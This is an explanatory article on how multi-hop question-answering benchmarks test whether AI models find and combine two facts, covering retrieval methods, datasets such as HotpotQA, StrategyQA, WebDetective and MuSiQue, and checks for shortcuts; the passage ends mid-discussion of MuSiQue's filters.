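# Testing whether AI models can find and combine two facts from a large corpus

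## What a two-fact question tests

Multi-hop question answering means answering a question by combining information from different places. Researchers use it to test language models because correctly answering a question that a single sentence settles is weak evidence that a model can reason from what it reads. The simplest case needs two facts and is common in ordinary work. A lawyer might check a client's habits against a bylaw, or a pharmacist might check one prescription against another, when nobody has already written down the conclusion.

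In an invented example, a large collection of short texts covers the people and towns of a region. One text contains "Mira Voss has kept bees in Tarn since 2020." Another, filed elsewhere, contains "Tarn has banned beekeeping since 2031." A user asks, "Since what year has Mira Voss been breaking a local rule?"

The answer is 2031. Neither sentence mentions anyone breaking a rule, so a model has to infer that Voss's beekeeping is illegal under Tarn's ban and that the offence must have begun at the later of the two dates. If the ban had come in 2015, the answer would be 2020, the year she started. The inference also assumes that the ban makes no exception for existing beekeepers, and test authors have to watch for loopholes of this kind.

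This question contains few clues. It mentions neither bees nor Tarn. The name leads to the first fact, but the question shares only the words "since" and "has" with the second, and many other sentences contain those words.

### The terms, on this example

The *corpus* is the whole collection of texts, and each text is a *passage*. The test's creators label the two passages that hold the needed facts as *gold passages*, but the model never sees these labels. Every other passage is a *distractor*, including both unrelated texts, such as a bus timetable, and near misses, such as a beekeeping ban in the next town.

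*Lookup* means finding or recalling one stored fact, as in answering "Since when has Mira Voss kept bees?" or "Since when has Tarn banned beekeeping?" *Composition* means deriving an answer from two facts when neither states it alone. A *hop* uses one fact to get from a known item to a new one. The first hop here goes from Mira Voss to beekeeping in Tarn, and the second goes from beekeeping in Tarn to the ban of 2031. Beekeeping in Tarn is the *bridge*, the item that links the two facts but is not named in the question. This bridge combines a place and an activity, whereas in most published tests the bridge is a single person or thing.

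Papers count hops differently, so their numbers are not always comparable. *A Survey on Multi-hop Question Answering and Generation* (Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt, 2022) notes that a hop can mean a step between documents in one dataset and a step between sections of one document in another. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) counts the facts that a model must integrate, which gives the Voss question two hops. *CoverSynth* (Sharma, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) counts dependencies between pieces of evidence, which gives the same question a depth of one. It assigns depth only where resolving one piece of evidence provides the key for locating the next, so a question that needs two independent facts gains breadth but no depth.

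Mavi and colleagues also offer a formal definition: a question is multi-hop if some set of more than one passage entails its answer. Read literally, this is too broad, because it includes questions that a single passage can answer. That passage and any irrelevant one would together still entail the answer. They clearly intend to exclude such questions, but a usable test has to state explicitly that neither fact is enough alone.

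### How a retriever ranks passages

A corpus is often too big to give to the model whole. *Cross-Granularity Hypergraph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Multi-hop Question Answering* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual reasons: models accept only so much input, long inputs cost more, and irrelevant text adds noise. Most systems therefore use a *retriever*, a search program that scores every passage against a query and passes the *k* highest-scoring ones, the "top k", to the model. With *k* set to 5, the model doesn't see the passage at rank 6.

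One standard way of scoring is BM25, a formula that rewards shared words:

$$\text{score}(D,Q)=\sum_{i}\text{IDF}(q_i)\cdot\frac{f(q_i,D)\,(k_1+1)}{f(q_i,D)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|D|}{\text{avgdl}}\right)}$$

Here $f(q_i,D)$ is the number of times the query word $q_i$ occurs in passage $D$, $|D|$ is the passage's length, and avgdl is the average passage length. The constants $k_1$ and $b$ limit the effect of repetition and passage length. Inverse document frequency (IDF), which gives rare words more weight, is the most important factor for the Voss question. If $n$ of the corpus's $N$ passages contain a word, its IDF is $\ln\left(1+\frac{N-n+0.5}{n+0.5}\right)$.

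Suppose the corpus has 10,000 passages of equal length. "Mira" and "Voss" each occur in one of them, "since" in 3,000 and "has" in 5,000. A word that occurs once in a passage of average length adds its IDF to the passage's score, which is 8.8 for each of the two names, 1.2 for "since" and 0.7 for "has". The passage about Voss scores 19.5 and ranks first. The passage about the ban scores 1.9, the same as every other passage that contains "since" and "has" (about 1,500 of them, if the two words occur independently), and well below a note on parking that contains the phrase "local rule".

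The other standard way compares meanings. A neural network called an encoder turns a text into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that can be treated as a point in space, and the retriever returns the passages whose points are closest to the query's. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, made this work at scale. They trained one encoder for questions and one for passages, so that a question's point would be close to that of a passage that answers it, and computed the points for about 21 million Wikipedia passages in advance. They measured closeness by the dot product of the two embeddings. Their example is a question about the "bad guy" in The Lord of the Rings, whose answer is in a sentence about "the villain Sauron". Embeddings can match "bad guy" with "villain", which BM25 can't do because the words are different.

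The embedding retriever put a passage containing the answer in its top 20 results for 78.4% of questions that people had typed into Google, compared with 59.1% for BM25. On SQuAD, whose annotators wrote each question while looking at the passage, BM25 did better, with 68.8% to the embedding retriever's 63.2%. Karpukhin and colleagues attribute this partly to annotators reusing words from the passage in their questions. Anyone who writes a two-fact question while looking at the two facts risks reusing their words in the same way.

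Embeddings might help a little with the Voss question. "Rule" and "banned" are close in meaning, so the ban should be nearer to the question than a bus timetable is. But so should every other ban and bylaw in the corpus, because nothing in the question would place a rule about bees nearer than a rule about parking.

The accuracy measure also needs to change. Karpukhin and colleagues count a search as successful if any retrieved passage contains the answer. By that standard, retrieving the Tarn ban alone would count because it contains "2031". But a model given only the ban would have no basis for connecting it with Voss. A better measure for two-fact questions is *complete-evidence recall*, the share of questions for which every gold passage is retrieved.

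### Three places where the facts can lie

The same two-fact question tests different things depending on whether the facts are in an external corpus, in the prompt (the text the model receives with the question) or in the model's weights (the numerical values learned in training).

With an external corpus, the system has to find both facts and then compose them, and a wrong answer does not show which step failed. If the facts are in the prompt, the system only has to pick two sentences out of that text and compose them, which may still be hard if there are many distractors. In a *closed-book* test, which tests the weights, the model gets no text to consult and must recall both facts before it can combine them. The Voss question would work closed-book only if the model had first been trained on the two sentences, so closed-book tests mostly use real facts, as in Detkov and colleagues' example,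 "In what year was the director of Jaws born?"

A model can do much better when a fact is in its prompt than when the fact must be retrieved from a corpus. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Keep It InMind*, built 125 tasks in which a user mentions a personal fact and, many conversations later, makes a request that the fact should affect. For example, a user who has mentioned having a cat asks about lilies for a centrepiece, and many lilies are poisonous to cats. With the personal fact in the prompt, GPT-5-mini handled 84.0% of the requests correctly. When a retriever had to fetch the fact from stored conversations, no configuration got above 16.0%. The search seldom delivered the fact for these requests, although some of the same systems produced it nearly every time when asked for it directly.

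This is the published work most similar to the Voss question, but it differs in two ways. The knowledge that links cat and lilies is stored in the model's weights, whereas the ban in Tarn is in an additional passage that the retriever has to find. The size of the gap is also partly due to the design, because Li and colleagues discarded 700 of their 1,000 candidate tasks in which the fact resembled the request too closely. The result therefore shows how badly search can do when wording offers no help, but not how often that happens in practice.

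Models can also be better at combining facts given in the prompt than facts stored in their weights. Detkov and colleagues tested three open models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, on chains of facts from Wikidata, a public database of structured facts. They kept 200 chains of each length and switched off the models' written-out reasoning. When the prompt contained the two facts among 16 decoy chains, all three models combined them correctly every time. From memory, they did so only 37–64% of the time, even though the researchers had first confirmed that the model could answer each single-fact question. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) cites earlier work showing that models that fail to combine facts in their weights do not show the same failure with facts in the prompt, which is a reason to study the two separately.

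That perfect score should not suggest that anything in a prompt is easy to combine. In a second experiment Detkov and colleagues gave models a list of connections among 50–60 arbitrarily labelled points. The same three could name a direct neighbour of a given point 99–100% of the time, but a point exactly two steps away only 9–40% of the time. (The second task is a bit harder than two hops, since the model must also rule out points with a direct connection.)

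Their results also show why invented names are useful. In the prompt-only condition, they replaced every real name with a made-up one so that models could not rely on remembered facts. Accuracy on six-fact chains was 4–29% with invented names and 36–71% with real ones. Some of that difference may come from made-up names being harder to keep track of, but much of it is probably from models recalling facts from training. A test that puts famous facts in the prompt therefore measures both recall and the ability to combine the facts given. A question about Mira Voss avoids this problem because she is fictional and her offence begins in 2031.

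### HotpotQA, and why comparison questions are easier

*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) set the pattern for this kind of test. It collected 112,779 questions from paid online workers, who saw two Wikipedia paragraphs at a time and wrote a question that needed both. The workers also marked the sentences that supported the answer. For *bridge questions*, the first paragraph linked to an article, and the second was that article's opening paragraph. The paper's example is "when was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?", where one first has to work out that the singer is Thom Yorke, the "bridge entity", and then find his birthday. For *comparison questions*, the paragraphs described two entries from one of 42 lists of similar things, such as basketball players, and the worker asked which had more of something or whether they had something in common.

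HotpotQA asks the same kinds of question in two settings. In the distractor setting, which is a prompt test, the model receives ten paragraphs: two that contain the facts it needs and eight that a word-matching search picked for their resemblance to the question. In the full-wiki setting, which is a corpus test, the model has to search the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles, more than five million of them. HotpotQA's creators judged that about 6% of a sample of 100 questions needed only one of the two paragraphs, a weakness that a later dataset, MuSiQue, was designed to remove. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (Ho, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) introduced 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose 192,606 questions come from templates filled with facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata. The questions are of four types (comparison, two kinds of bridge question,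 and a mixture of bridge and comparison). Each comes with ten paragraphs and an explicit record of the steps to the answer.

A comparison question such as "Who has kept bees longer, Mira Voss or Jon Hale?" requires a system to find two facts and combine them. In the terms of Sharma and colleagues, though, it has breadth without depth. It names both people, so there is no bridge to discover. A single query can match both passages, and a system that runs two searches can run them in either order.

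Yang and colleagues saw the effect in their own baseline, a 2018 model that they scored by F1, the word overlap between its answer and the correct one on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Question type | Ten paragraphs given | All of Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 59.09 | 30.42 |
| Comparison | 55.05 | 50.70 |

Although the model is long obsolete, its results suggest that comparison questions make the two facts easier to find but not easier to combine. When the model was given the relevant paragraphs, it did slightly worse on comparison questions than on the other type. It did better on them only when it had to search for the paragraphs itself.

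Retrieval with more recent embeddings shows the same pattern. Kumar (2026), in *Verification Without Sufficiency*, measured how well embedding similarity separates gold paragraphs from distractors in HotpotQA, using AUC, which is roughly the probability that a gold paragraph outscores a random distractor (0.5 is no better than guessing). On 157 comparison questions, AUC was 0.972 for gold paragraphs that contain the answer and 0.969 for those that do not. On 543 bridge questions, the figures were 0.796 and 0.927. One of Kumar's examples asks which government post was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. The film's paragraph is easy to find because its title is in the question, but the answer is in the paragraph on Shirley Temple, whose name is not.

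An AUC of 0.796 means that about one distractor in five outscores the paragraph with the answer. This is a minor problem when there are only ten paragraphs. In a corpus of millions, the share would be smaller, because HotpotQA's distractors were chosen for their resemblance to the question, but even a tiny share of millions is enough to push a passage out of the top 20.

The label "comparison" is only a proxy for whether the question names the second item, which is what matters. *Regime-Conditional Retrieval* (Bacellar, 2026) checked whether the title of the second gold passage appears in the question. On HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, that check predicted with over 95% accuracy whether the question or the bridge passage made the better query for finding the second passage. Test designers can run the check on their own questions in minutes. They should report results separately for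 questions that name the second item and questions that don't, since a good average can come mostly from the first group.

HotpotQA's bridge questions still help the searcher more than the Voss question does. "The singer and songwriter of Radiohead" describes the missing person well enough to find him, and "born" shows what to look up next. A hint-free question doesn't lay out these steps, so the system has to work out for itself that it should look for a rule about bees.

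## Writing questions that do not give away the facts

Designers of two-fact tests often want questions that "cannot be split into sub-questions", because a model given the sub-questions only has to answer them in turn. The phrase can mean three things, and only two of them can be true of a two-fact question.

A question is *implicit* if its wording doesn't show how to split it into smaller questions. Geva, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) give an example in their title, *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* To answer it, one has to think of comparing when Aristotle lived with when the laptop was invented. "Was Aristotle alive when the laptop was invented?" has the same answer but makes the comparison explicit.

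A question is *dependent* if nobody can write a usable second search before finding the first fact. *Hi-Q* (Kim, Park and Han, 2026) discusses a question about when "the battle of the birthplace of the performer of III" started. The wording lists every step, so the question isn't implicit. It is still dependent, because a search for the birthplace is likely to return the wrong results until the system has identified the performer as Stanton Moore.

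A question is *indivisible* if even someone who already has both facts cannot split it. No two-fact question is indivisible, because one can always ask for fact A, ask for fact B, and then ask what follows from them. The question about Mira Voss splits into "What does she do, where, and since when?", "Since when has Tarn banned beekeeping?" and "Which year is later?" StrategyQA, a dataset by Geva and colleagues, has 2,780 questions, most of them implicit. Paid workers wrote a split for every one, using placeholders such as "#1" for the answer to an earlier step. When two workers split the same 50 questions separately, they followed the same line of reasoning on 44.

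A designer who insists on indivisible questions will therefore end up with no two-fact questions at all. The demands that make sense are implicitness and dependence, and a question can have either without the other:

| | Both searches can start at once | The second search needs the first fact |
|---|---|---|
| **Wording gives the steps** | Who has kept bees longer, Mira Voss or Jon Hale? | When was the singer of Radiohead born? |
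| **Wording hides the steps** | Did Aristotle use a laptop? | Since what year has Mira Voss been breaking a local rule? |

Geva and colleagues' rule of thumb is that a question is explicit if the steps for answering it need only the question's own words, their inflections and function words such as "of" and "when", and implicit if the steps need new content words. The rule works only when the corpus can answer the steps. "What items did Aristotle use?" followed by "Is a laptop among them?" adds almost no new words, but no encyclopedia lists everything Aristotle used. "Which local rules has Mira Voss been breaking?" also stays close to the original wording, but no passage answers it. Steps that the corpus can answer need the words "beekeeping" and "Tarn", which are not in the original question, so that question is implicit.

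A designer can plan a question from the start so that each step depends on the one before. For *LAKEQA*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had annotators take a fact from one document, then find a second document and write a sub-question that needs the first answer, and continue the chain in the same way. The annotators then merged the chain into one question and replaced any words that would identify a file. For instance, "vadir", part of a file's name, became "violent incidents in New York City public schools". GPT-5.2 gave exactly the right answer to 18.37% of the questions, but each question draws on about 13 documents, so the score is weak evidence of how well the model combines two facts.

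### One question in three wordings

Two kinds of hint can make a question easier without naming the bridge. *Demystifying Deep Search* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both with the Australian footballer Kane Cornes. The version without hints is "Who is the father of Kane Cornes?" "Who is the husband of the stepmother of the brother of Kane Cornes?" contains a path hint, because it lists the steps in order. The other kind of hint is an identifying description, as in a question asking for a former footballer who presents on the radio station 5AA and is at least 20 years older than his wife, a 2007 Labor candidate. The model can then look for anyone who fits the description, as in the benchmark BrowseComp and its fixed-corpus version, BrowseComp-Plus.

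The Voss question can take the same three forms:

| Wording | Work left to the model |
|---|---|
| **Path hint:** "Which is later, the year Mira Voss took up her hobby or the year the town where she pursues it banned it?" | Find the hobby and the town, put them into a second search, and compare the dates as instructed |
| **Identifying description:** "In what year after 2020 did Mira Voss's town ban the keeping of insects for honey?" | Find a ban that fits the description and, if several towns have one, check which town is hers |
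| **Hint-free:** "Since what year has Mira Voss been breaking a local rule?" | Find out what she does, suspect that a rule forbids it, search for that rule, and realise that the offence began at the later date |

The identifying description is the biggest problem here. "Ban", "insects" and "honey" all point to the Tarn passage, so one search could find it. If Tarn is the only town in the corpus with such a ban after 2020, the model can look up the answer there without using the passage about Voss.

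Even the hint-free version contains a clue, because "local rule" reveals that there is a rule to find. A designer could remove the clue by asking "What has changed for Mira Voss since 2020?", but that question has many correct answers, so nobody could mark it reliably. A question has to state what the user wants to know without stating how to find it.

*Evaluating the Search Agent in a Parallel World* (2026) measures how much help affects performance by varying the help while keeping the question fixed, which avoids changing the question's meaning by accident. Models answer in three settings: with all the evidence provided, with guidance on writing search queries, and with only the question and basic tool instructions. The drop in performance from the second setting to the third estimates the effect of having to work out what to search for.

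However, hints don't always improve the final answer. *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (2026) compares open-ended instructions, such as to check whether some claims are accurate, with instructions that also reveal where to look. The hints raised the rate at which agents reached the decisive evidence by 3.2 percentage points on Wikipedia tasks, 9.0 on Reddit tasks and 16.0 on shopping tasks. Correct final decisions rose by 7.9 points on Reddit and 11.4 on shopping, but on Wikipedia they didn't rise on average, and five of the eight models did worse. Because hints can help a model find the evidence without helping it draw the right conclusion, a test should score these two steps separately.

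### Getting people to write implicit questions

To keep workers from reusing the wording of the evidence, Geva and colleagues showed them only the title of a Wikipedia article, such as "silk", a short description, and whether the answer should be yes or no. The workers wrote a question and listed the facts needed to answer it. A second group then split the question into steps, and a third searched Wikipedia for paragraphs that answered each step.

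A filter rejected any question that at least four of five existing models answered correctly. It also rejected any question that all three models in a second set answered correctly. The researchers kept retraining this second set on the growing dataset so that the models would pick up repeated patterns. The filter rejected more than half of the candidate questions. Two of the researchers then judged 100 of the accepted questions and found that 81 were both implicit and multi-step, so the procedure still let through a fair number of unsuitable questions.

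Word-matching search found few of the paragraphs needed to answer the questions. BM25 placed only 17.4% of them in its top ten when the query was the question itself. Searching separately for each step in the human-written breakdown of the question raised this to 28.2%.

StrategyQA's yes-or-no answers are a weakness that designers should avoid. Always giving the more common answer was right 53.9% of the time, and a 2021 model scored 63.6% without any passages. It scored the same with the passages that BM25 found for the question, and 70.7% with the correct ones. The researchers, with access to Wikipedia, scored 87% on a sample of 100 questions. The gap between guessing and success is so small that the test can barely show whether a model used the evidence. A model is far less likely to guess correctly when the answer is a year or a name.

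### Links that the model has to infer

Another way to avoid shared words is to make the model supply the link between question and passage from its own knowledge. NoLiMa (short for "No Literal Matching"), a benchmark that Modarressi and colleagues published in 2025, tests this with a single sentence placed in a long, irrelevant text. *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025) gives an example in which the sentence places Yuki's home next to the Semper Opera House and the question is which character has been to Dresden. To answer, the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden.

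Small models do much worse on this than on ordinary reading tasks. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B answered 36.7% of NoLiMa questions correctly with 4,000 tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word) and 17.2% with 32,000. On a conventional question-answering task, it scored 86.4% and 77.0% at the same lengths. Some of the NoLiMa failures may come from gaps in knowledge, since a model that hasn't learned where the Semper Opera House is can't answer a question that depends on its location, even if it processes the text well.

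NoLiMa combines one fact from the prompt with one from the model's weights, like the cat and the lilies in the work of Li and colleagues. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) turns this into a test of two facts in the prompt by adding a second sentence that states the missing link. In a further variant, the added sentence contradicts a real-world fact, which shows whether a model is relying on the text or on memory. For example, a test could place the Semper Opera House in Leipzig instead of Dresden and ask who has been to Leipzig.

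*IMPLIRET* (Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) pairs simple questions with passages that state the needed fact only indirectly. For example, "Which bag costs $1,600?" goes with a passage that prices a Prada bag at $2,000 and a Gucci bag at 20% less. Other questions require working out a date from "seven days ago" or knowing that Big Ben is in the UK. Each search covers 1,500 short chats or forum posts, exactly one of which answers the question.

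The best of six retrievers averaged 14.91 on nDCG@10, which measures how high the right document ranks within the top ten (100 means it always comes first). The documents come in groups of 30 that share a speaker or a discussion topic, so a retriever can narrow the search to one group by surface clues alone. A retriever that did this and then ranked the 30 documents at random would score about 15, so the six retrievers seem to have got almost nothing from the indirect facts.

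Reading the documents was also hard for OpenAI's o4-mini. It produced 92.74% of the words in the correct answers when given only the right document, but 55.54% when 29 similar documents were added.

A two-fact test should state each fact plainly. If the Tarn passage read "the 2019 rule on wasps will cover bees twelve years on", a model might fail to retrieve it because of the missing bridge or the roundabout phrasing, and the score wouldn't show which.

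### How WebDetective removes hints and shortcuts

A question without hints can still be too easy if the corpus contains a shortcut to the answer. For example, a search for Kane Cornes's father might return a page that names him directly. Song and colleagues therefore built WebDetective, a benchmark that also controls what the model can access.

They started with simple questions whose subject and answer each have a Wikipedia page. For each question, they removed the direct link between the two pages and had a program find the shortest remaining route through Wikipedia's links. From each page on the route, they took the sentence that links to the next page. For example, one route runs from Kane Cornes through his brother Chad and Chad's stepmother Nicole to Nicole's husband, Graham Cornes.

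During the test, the software hides the name of each person or thing in the chain until the model has opened the page before it. Nicole's name, for example, is supposed to stay hidden until the model visits Chad's page. This should prevent the model from skipping part of the chain through a lucky search.

Most routes through Wikipedia have nothing to do with the question, so Song and colleagues ran three automatic checks with one strong model, Qwen3-235B. The model had to fail when it saw only the question, succeed when it also saw all the linking sentences, and fail again when any one of those sentences was missing. Two researchers then reviewed about 450 questions that had passed, spending two to three minutes on each, and kept 200. They rejected the others because the route didn't bear on the question, the logic had gaps or the wording contained subtle hints. More than half of the questions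 that passed the automatic checks were unusable, which is a strong argument for human review.

Of the 200 questions, 55% need two hops and 31% need three. The headline scores combine these with questions that need longer chains, so they don't measure only how well models combine two facts.

### What the 25 models scored

Song and colleagues call a model's evidence *sufficient* for a question if it includes every fact in the chain. A fact counts if the model opened the page that contains it or can supply it from memory in a separate fill-in-the-blank test, with prompts such as "Kane Cornes has brother ___". Evidence from a different route is also sufficient if another language model can answer the question from it.

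Two further scores cover what the model does next. Let $S$ be the questions with sufficient evidence and $I$ the rest, and let $A$ be the questions the model tries to answer, $C$ those it answers correctly and $R$ those it refuses. Then

$$\text{use of evidence}=\frac{2\,|C\cap S|}{|S|+|A|},\qquad \text{good refusal}=\frac{2\,|R\cap I|}{|R|+|I|}.$$

Both are F1 scores, which balance two kinds of error. A model scores well on use of evidence if it answers correctly whenever it has sufficient evidence and rarely tries to answer otherwise. It scores well on good refusal if it declines to answer when, and only when, its evidence is insufficient.

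The best of the 25 models, OpenAI's o3-Pro, answered 56.0% of the questions correctly. GPT-5 and Grok-4 each scored 50.5%, and the weakest model scored 12.5%. With 200 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the order at the top is uncertain.

GPT-5 had sufficient evidence on 79.0% of the questions, more than any other model, yet got only 50.5% right. The difference between those figures actually understates its trouble, as the counts behind the percentages show. GPT-5 had sufficient evidence on 158 questions and lacked it on 42. Its good-refusal score of 8.89% is 4/45, which means that it refused three times, twice with good reason. It therefore attempted 197 answers, and its use-of-evidence score of 49.58% is 176/355, which gives 88 correct answers with sufficient evidence. The same arithmetic works for other models:

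| Model | Correct, of 200 | Correct with sufficient evidence | Correct without it | Refused without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-Pro | 112 | 83 of 142 | 29 of 58 | 3 of 58 |
| GPT-5 | 101 | 88 of 158 | 13 of 42 | 2 of 42 |
| Grok-4 | 101 | 84 of 148 | 17 of 52 | 19 of 52 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 89 | 75 of 148 | 14 of 52 | 13 of 52 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 48 | 11 of 32 | 37 of 168 | 23 of 168 |

GPT-5 thus failed on 70 (44%) of the 158 questions for which it had sufficient evidence. o3-Pro's lead over GPT-5 comes entirely from questions for which o3-Pro had insufficient evidence, half of which it answered correctly. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, gave more than three quarters of its correct answers without sufficient evidence. Readers could not see any of this from accuracy alone.

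Song and colleagues also tried to explain why models fail despite having sufficient evidence. They gave each model only the relevant sentences from the pages it had opened. If it still failed, they counted this as forgetting, meaning that the model didn't fill the gaps from memory. If it succeeded after failing in the real run, they attributed the original failure to clutter from the search. They conclude that forgetting is the more common problem, but their numbers don't fit their definitions. The two rates should add up to 100% of the failures, but GPT-5's are 17.72% for forgetting and 32.91% for clutter. These percentages match 28 and 52 of the 158 questions for which it had sufficient evidence. That makes 80 cases, but GPT-5 failed on only 70 of those questions, so the forgetting count must include some that it answered correctly in the real run. If the clutter count of 52 is right, clutter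 explains most of GPT-5's failures.

### Weak points in WebDetective's design

The Kane Cornes chain doesn't prove its answer. Kane and Chad might share only a mother, or Nicole might have divorced Chad's father and married someone who is neither man's father. Graham Cornes is Kane's father, so a model that guesses is marked correct, while one that declines to answer because of the gap is marked wrong. The automatic check missed this because it tested only whether Qwen3-235B named the right person. The method also makes such gaps more likely, since it removes the link most likely to lead to a plain statement of the answer and uses a less direct route instead. Some of the apparent failures to combine facts may therefore be reasonable caution.

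The masking is less strict than the description suggests. One question is about which compilation album includes a particular Belle and Sebastian song. The model is meant to find the album through the single on which the song first appeared, but Song and colleagues point out that it could instead use the band's discography. They accept such alternatives as valid, which is fair to the model, but masking therefore doesn't guarantee a unique path to the answer.

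A bigger problem is that models may answer from memory. The check was only that Qwen3-235B failed the question without evidence, and other models may know facts that it doesn't. This probably explains many of the correct answers that o3-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B gave without sufficient evidence. Using invented facts, like those about Mira Voss, would prevent models from answering from memory.

The limits on each run also affect the scores. Models could make up to 40 tool calls (searches or page visits), but their prompt could hold only 32,000 tokens, an average of 800 per call, including the model's own reasoning. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 can accept far more. Song and colleagues saw models reopen pages they had already read, lose track of what they had found and stop following instructions as the prompt filled up. A larger limit might reduce these problems. The public code, Alibaba-NLP's *WebDetective*,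 has a separate model for summarisation. If that model condenses the pages, it could drop a needed fact from a page that still counts as evidence found.

Song and colleagues built an agent, EvidenceLoop, that stores what it finds outside the prompt and fetches it when needed. With an updated version of DeepSeek-R1, it raised accuracy from 20.5% to 28.5%. Without the external store, its search score fell from 71.5% to 63.0%, while its score for using evidence barely changed, from 25.00% to 24.38%. This suggests that the prompt limit hurts finding facts more than combining them. But EvidenceLoop also runs several searches in parallel over several rounds, so the overall gain isn't due to storage alone.

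A direct test of the limit would settle the matter, but the published one is hard to trust. Song and colleagues report that accuracy levelled off at about 50% and barely changed when they raised Claude Opus 4.1's limit from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, but their main table lists the same model at 44.5% with 32,000 tokens. Chance variation between runs might explain that gap, but not the one for EvidenceLoop, which scores 49–56% in the scaling experiment and 25.0% in the main table. The scaling experiment may have used a different underlying model for EvidenceLoop, but its description doesn't name one. Until someone reconciles these figures, they can't show that prompt size has little effect on benchmark scores.

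All 25 models date from 2025, and no scores for 2026 models seem to have appeared. The 56.0% therefore reflects what strong systems could do in 2025, and current ones may do considerably better.

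## Checking that both facts are needed

WebDetective's designers used one model to confirm that every linking sentence was necessary, yet other models answered many of the questions without the full chain. A question can look as if it needs two facts while a model gets it right from one fact or none. Four shortcuts make this possible, and each has its own check:

| Shortcut | How it could spoil the Voss question | Check |
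|---|---|---|
| Recall from training | Voss is real, and the model has read about her case | Ask the question closed-book |
| One passage that suffices | The text about the ban adds that it put Mira Voss in breach | Show the model one gold passage at a time |
| Answer type | The corpus mentions only one ban, so its year is the only plausible answer | Blank out the name and see whether the answer stays the same |
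| A second route through the corpus | A court report elsewhere dates Voss's offence | Delete each gold passage in turn, keep everything else, and ask again |

The deletion check can expose all four shortcuts, because an answer that stays the same after a passage is deleted didn't depend on that passage. It doesn't show which shortcut the model took, so the other checks are still useful.

The closed-book check takes the least effort to run. Arya (2026), in *RECON*, gave three models 1,604 questions about computer-generated criminal, medical and financial cases, without the case files. The main evaluation left out the 190 questions (11.8%) that at least two models answered correctly. No model could have read about these cases in training, so the correct answers probably came from guessing, which some multiple-choice formats make easier. The check therefore catches guessable questions as well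 as memorised ones.

### The first audits of HotpotQA

In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (2019), Min, Wallace and colleagues tested HotpotQA with a model that could not combine information from different paragraphs. It read each question's ten paragraphs separately, proposed an answer from each, and returned the answer from the paragraph it rated most likely to contain one. It scored 67.08 F1, while the best published model at the time scored 69.76 on a separate set of questions.

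People could also answer bridge questions with one of the two gold paragraphs missing. Graduate students who saw only the paragraph with the answer and the eight distractors scored 82.06 F1 on 200 of these questions, compared with 87.37 for a group that saw all ten paragraphs.

Min and colleagues then examined 100 bridge questions to see why one paragraph was enough. Only 27 needed both paragraphs, and four had faulty answers. Another 35 could be answered from one paragraph because the distractors were too weak. The question about the actress who played Corliss Archer is one of these. Only one of its ten paragraphs describes an actress with a government post, so a reader can ignore the film. Of the rest, 26 contained a redundant clue and eight asked for something stated in a single sentence, so these 34 needed only one paragraph whatever the distractors were. The HotpotQA paper had put the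 share of such questions at about 6% in its own sample, which suggests that judging necessity by eye is unreliable.

Harder distractors helped only partly. When the researchers replaced the distractors with paragraphs that their single-paragraph model rated as likely to contain the answer, the model's score fell to 46.84. After they retrained it on distractors of the same kind, its score rose to 60.10.

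This audit showed that a model *could* do well without combining facts, but not the extent to which the leading models did so. *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) introduced a test that works on any model. The paper defines *disconnected reasoning* (DiRe) as reaching the answer without using either fact to select or interpret the other. In its example, the question is which country became independent when the Cold War started. A model can answer "India" without checking when the Cold War began, because only one passage gives a date of independence.

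The model answers each question twice, with a different needed fact removed each time. The test keeps the answer the model gave with more confidence. If that answer is correct, and the model also answered correctly with the full text, the success counts as disconnected. On the Voss question, a model might answer 2020 when the ban is missing and 2031 when the beekeeping is missing. If it is more confident in 2031, the correct answer, its success with the full text is little evidence that it combined the two facts.

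XLNet, a strong model at the time, scored 71.9 F1 on HotpotQA, but only 17.5 of those points came from connecting facts. A much simpler model got about as many points from connecting facts, so most of XLNet's apparent improvement over it came from shortcuts that don't require connecting them.

Trivedi and colleagues also proposed a stricter scoring method. Each question comes in three versions, one with both facts and two with one fact missing. The model gets credit only if it recognises which versions have enough information and answers the complete one correctly. This lowered the score XLNet could reach by disconnected reasoning from 59.8 to 40.7 F1.

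The DiRe test counts an answer as disconnected reasoning even if the model already knows the missing fact and combines it properly with the one it can see. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that this is unfair to the model. The problem matters more now than it did in 2020.

### How MuSiQue composes and filters its questions

The same research group then tried to build a dataset without these shortcuts, called *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021). They took simple questions from five existing datasets and looked for pairs in which the answer to one appears in the other. For example, the answer to "Who was the first President of Namibia?" is Sam Nujoma, and he appears in the question "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" Together they make "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?", and the answer is Hifikepunye Pohamba.

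Two filters removed pairs that a model could answer without the connection. For a pair with questions $q_1$ and $q_2$ and answers $a_1$ and $a_2$, a trained model $M$ had to satisfy

$$M(q_1;\varnothing)\neq a_1\quad\text{and}\quad M(q_2^{\text{masked}};C)\neq a_2.$$

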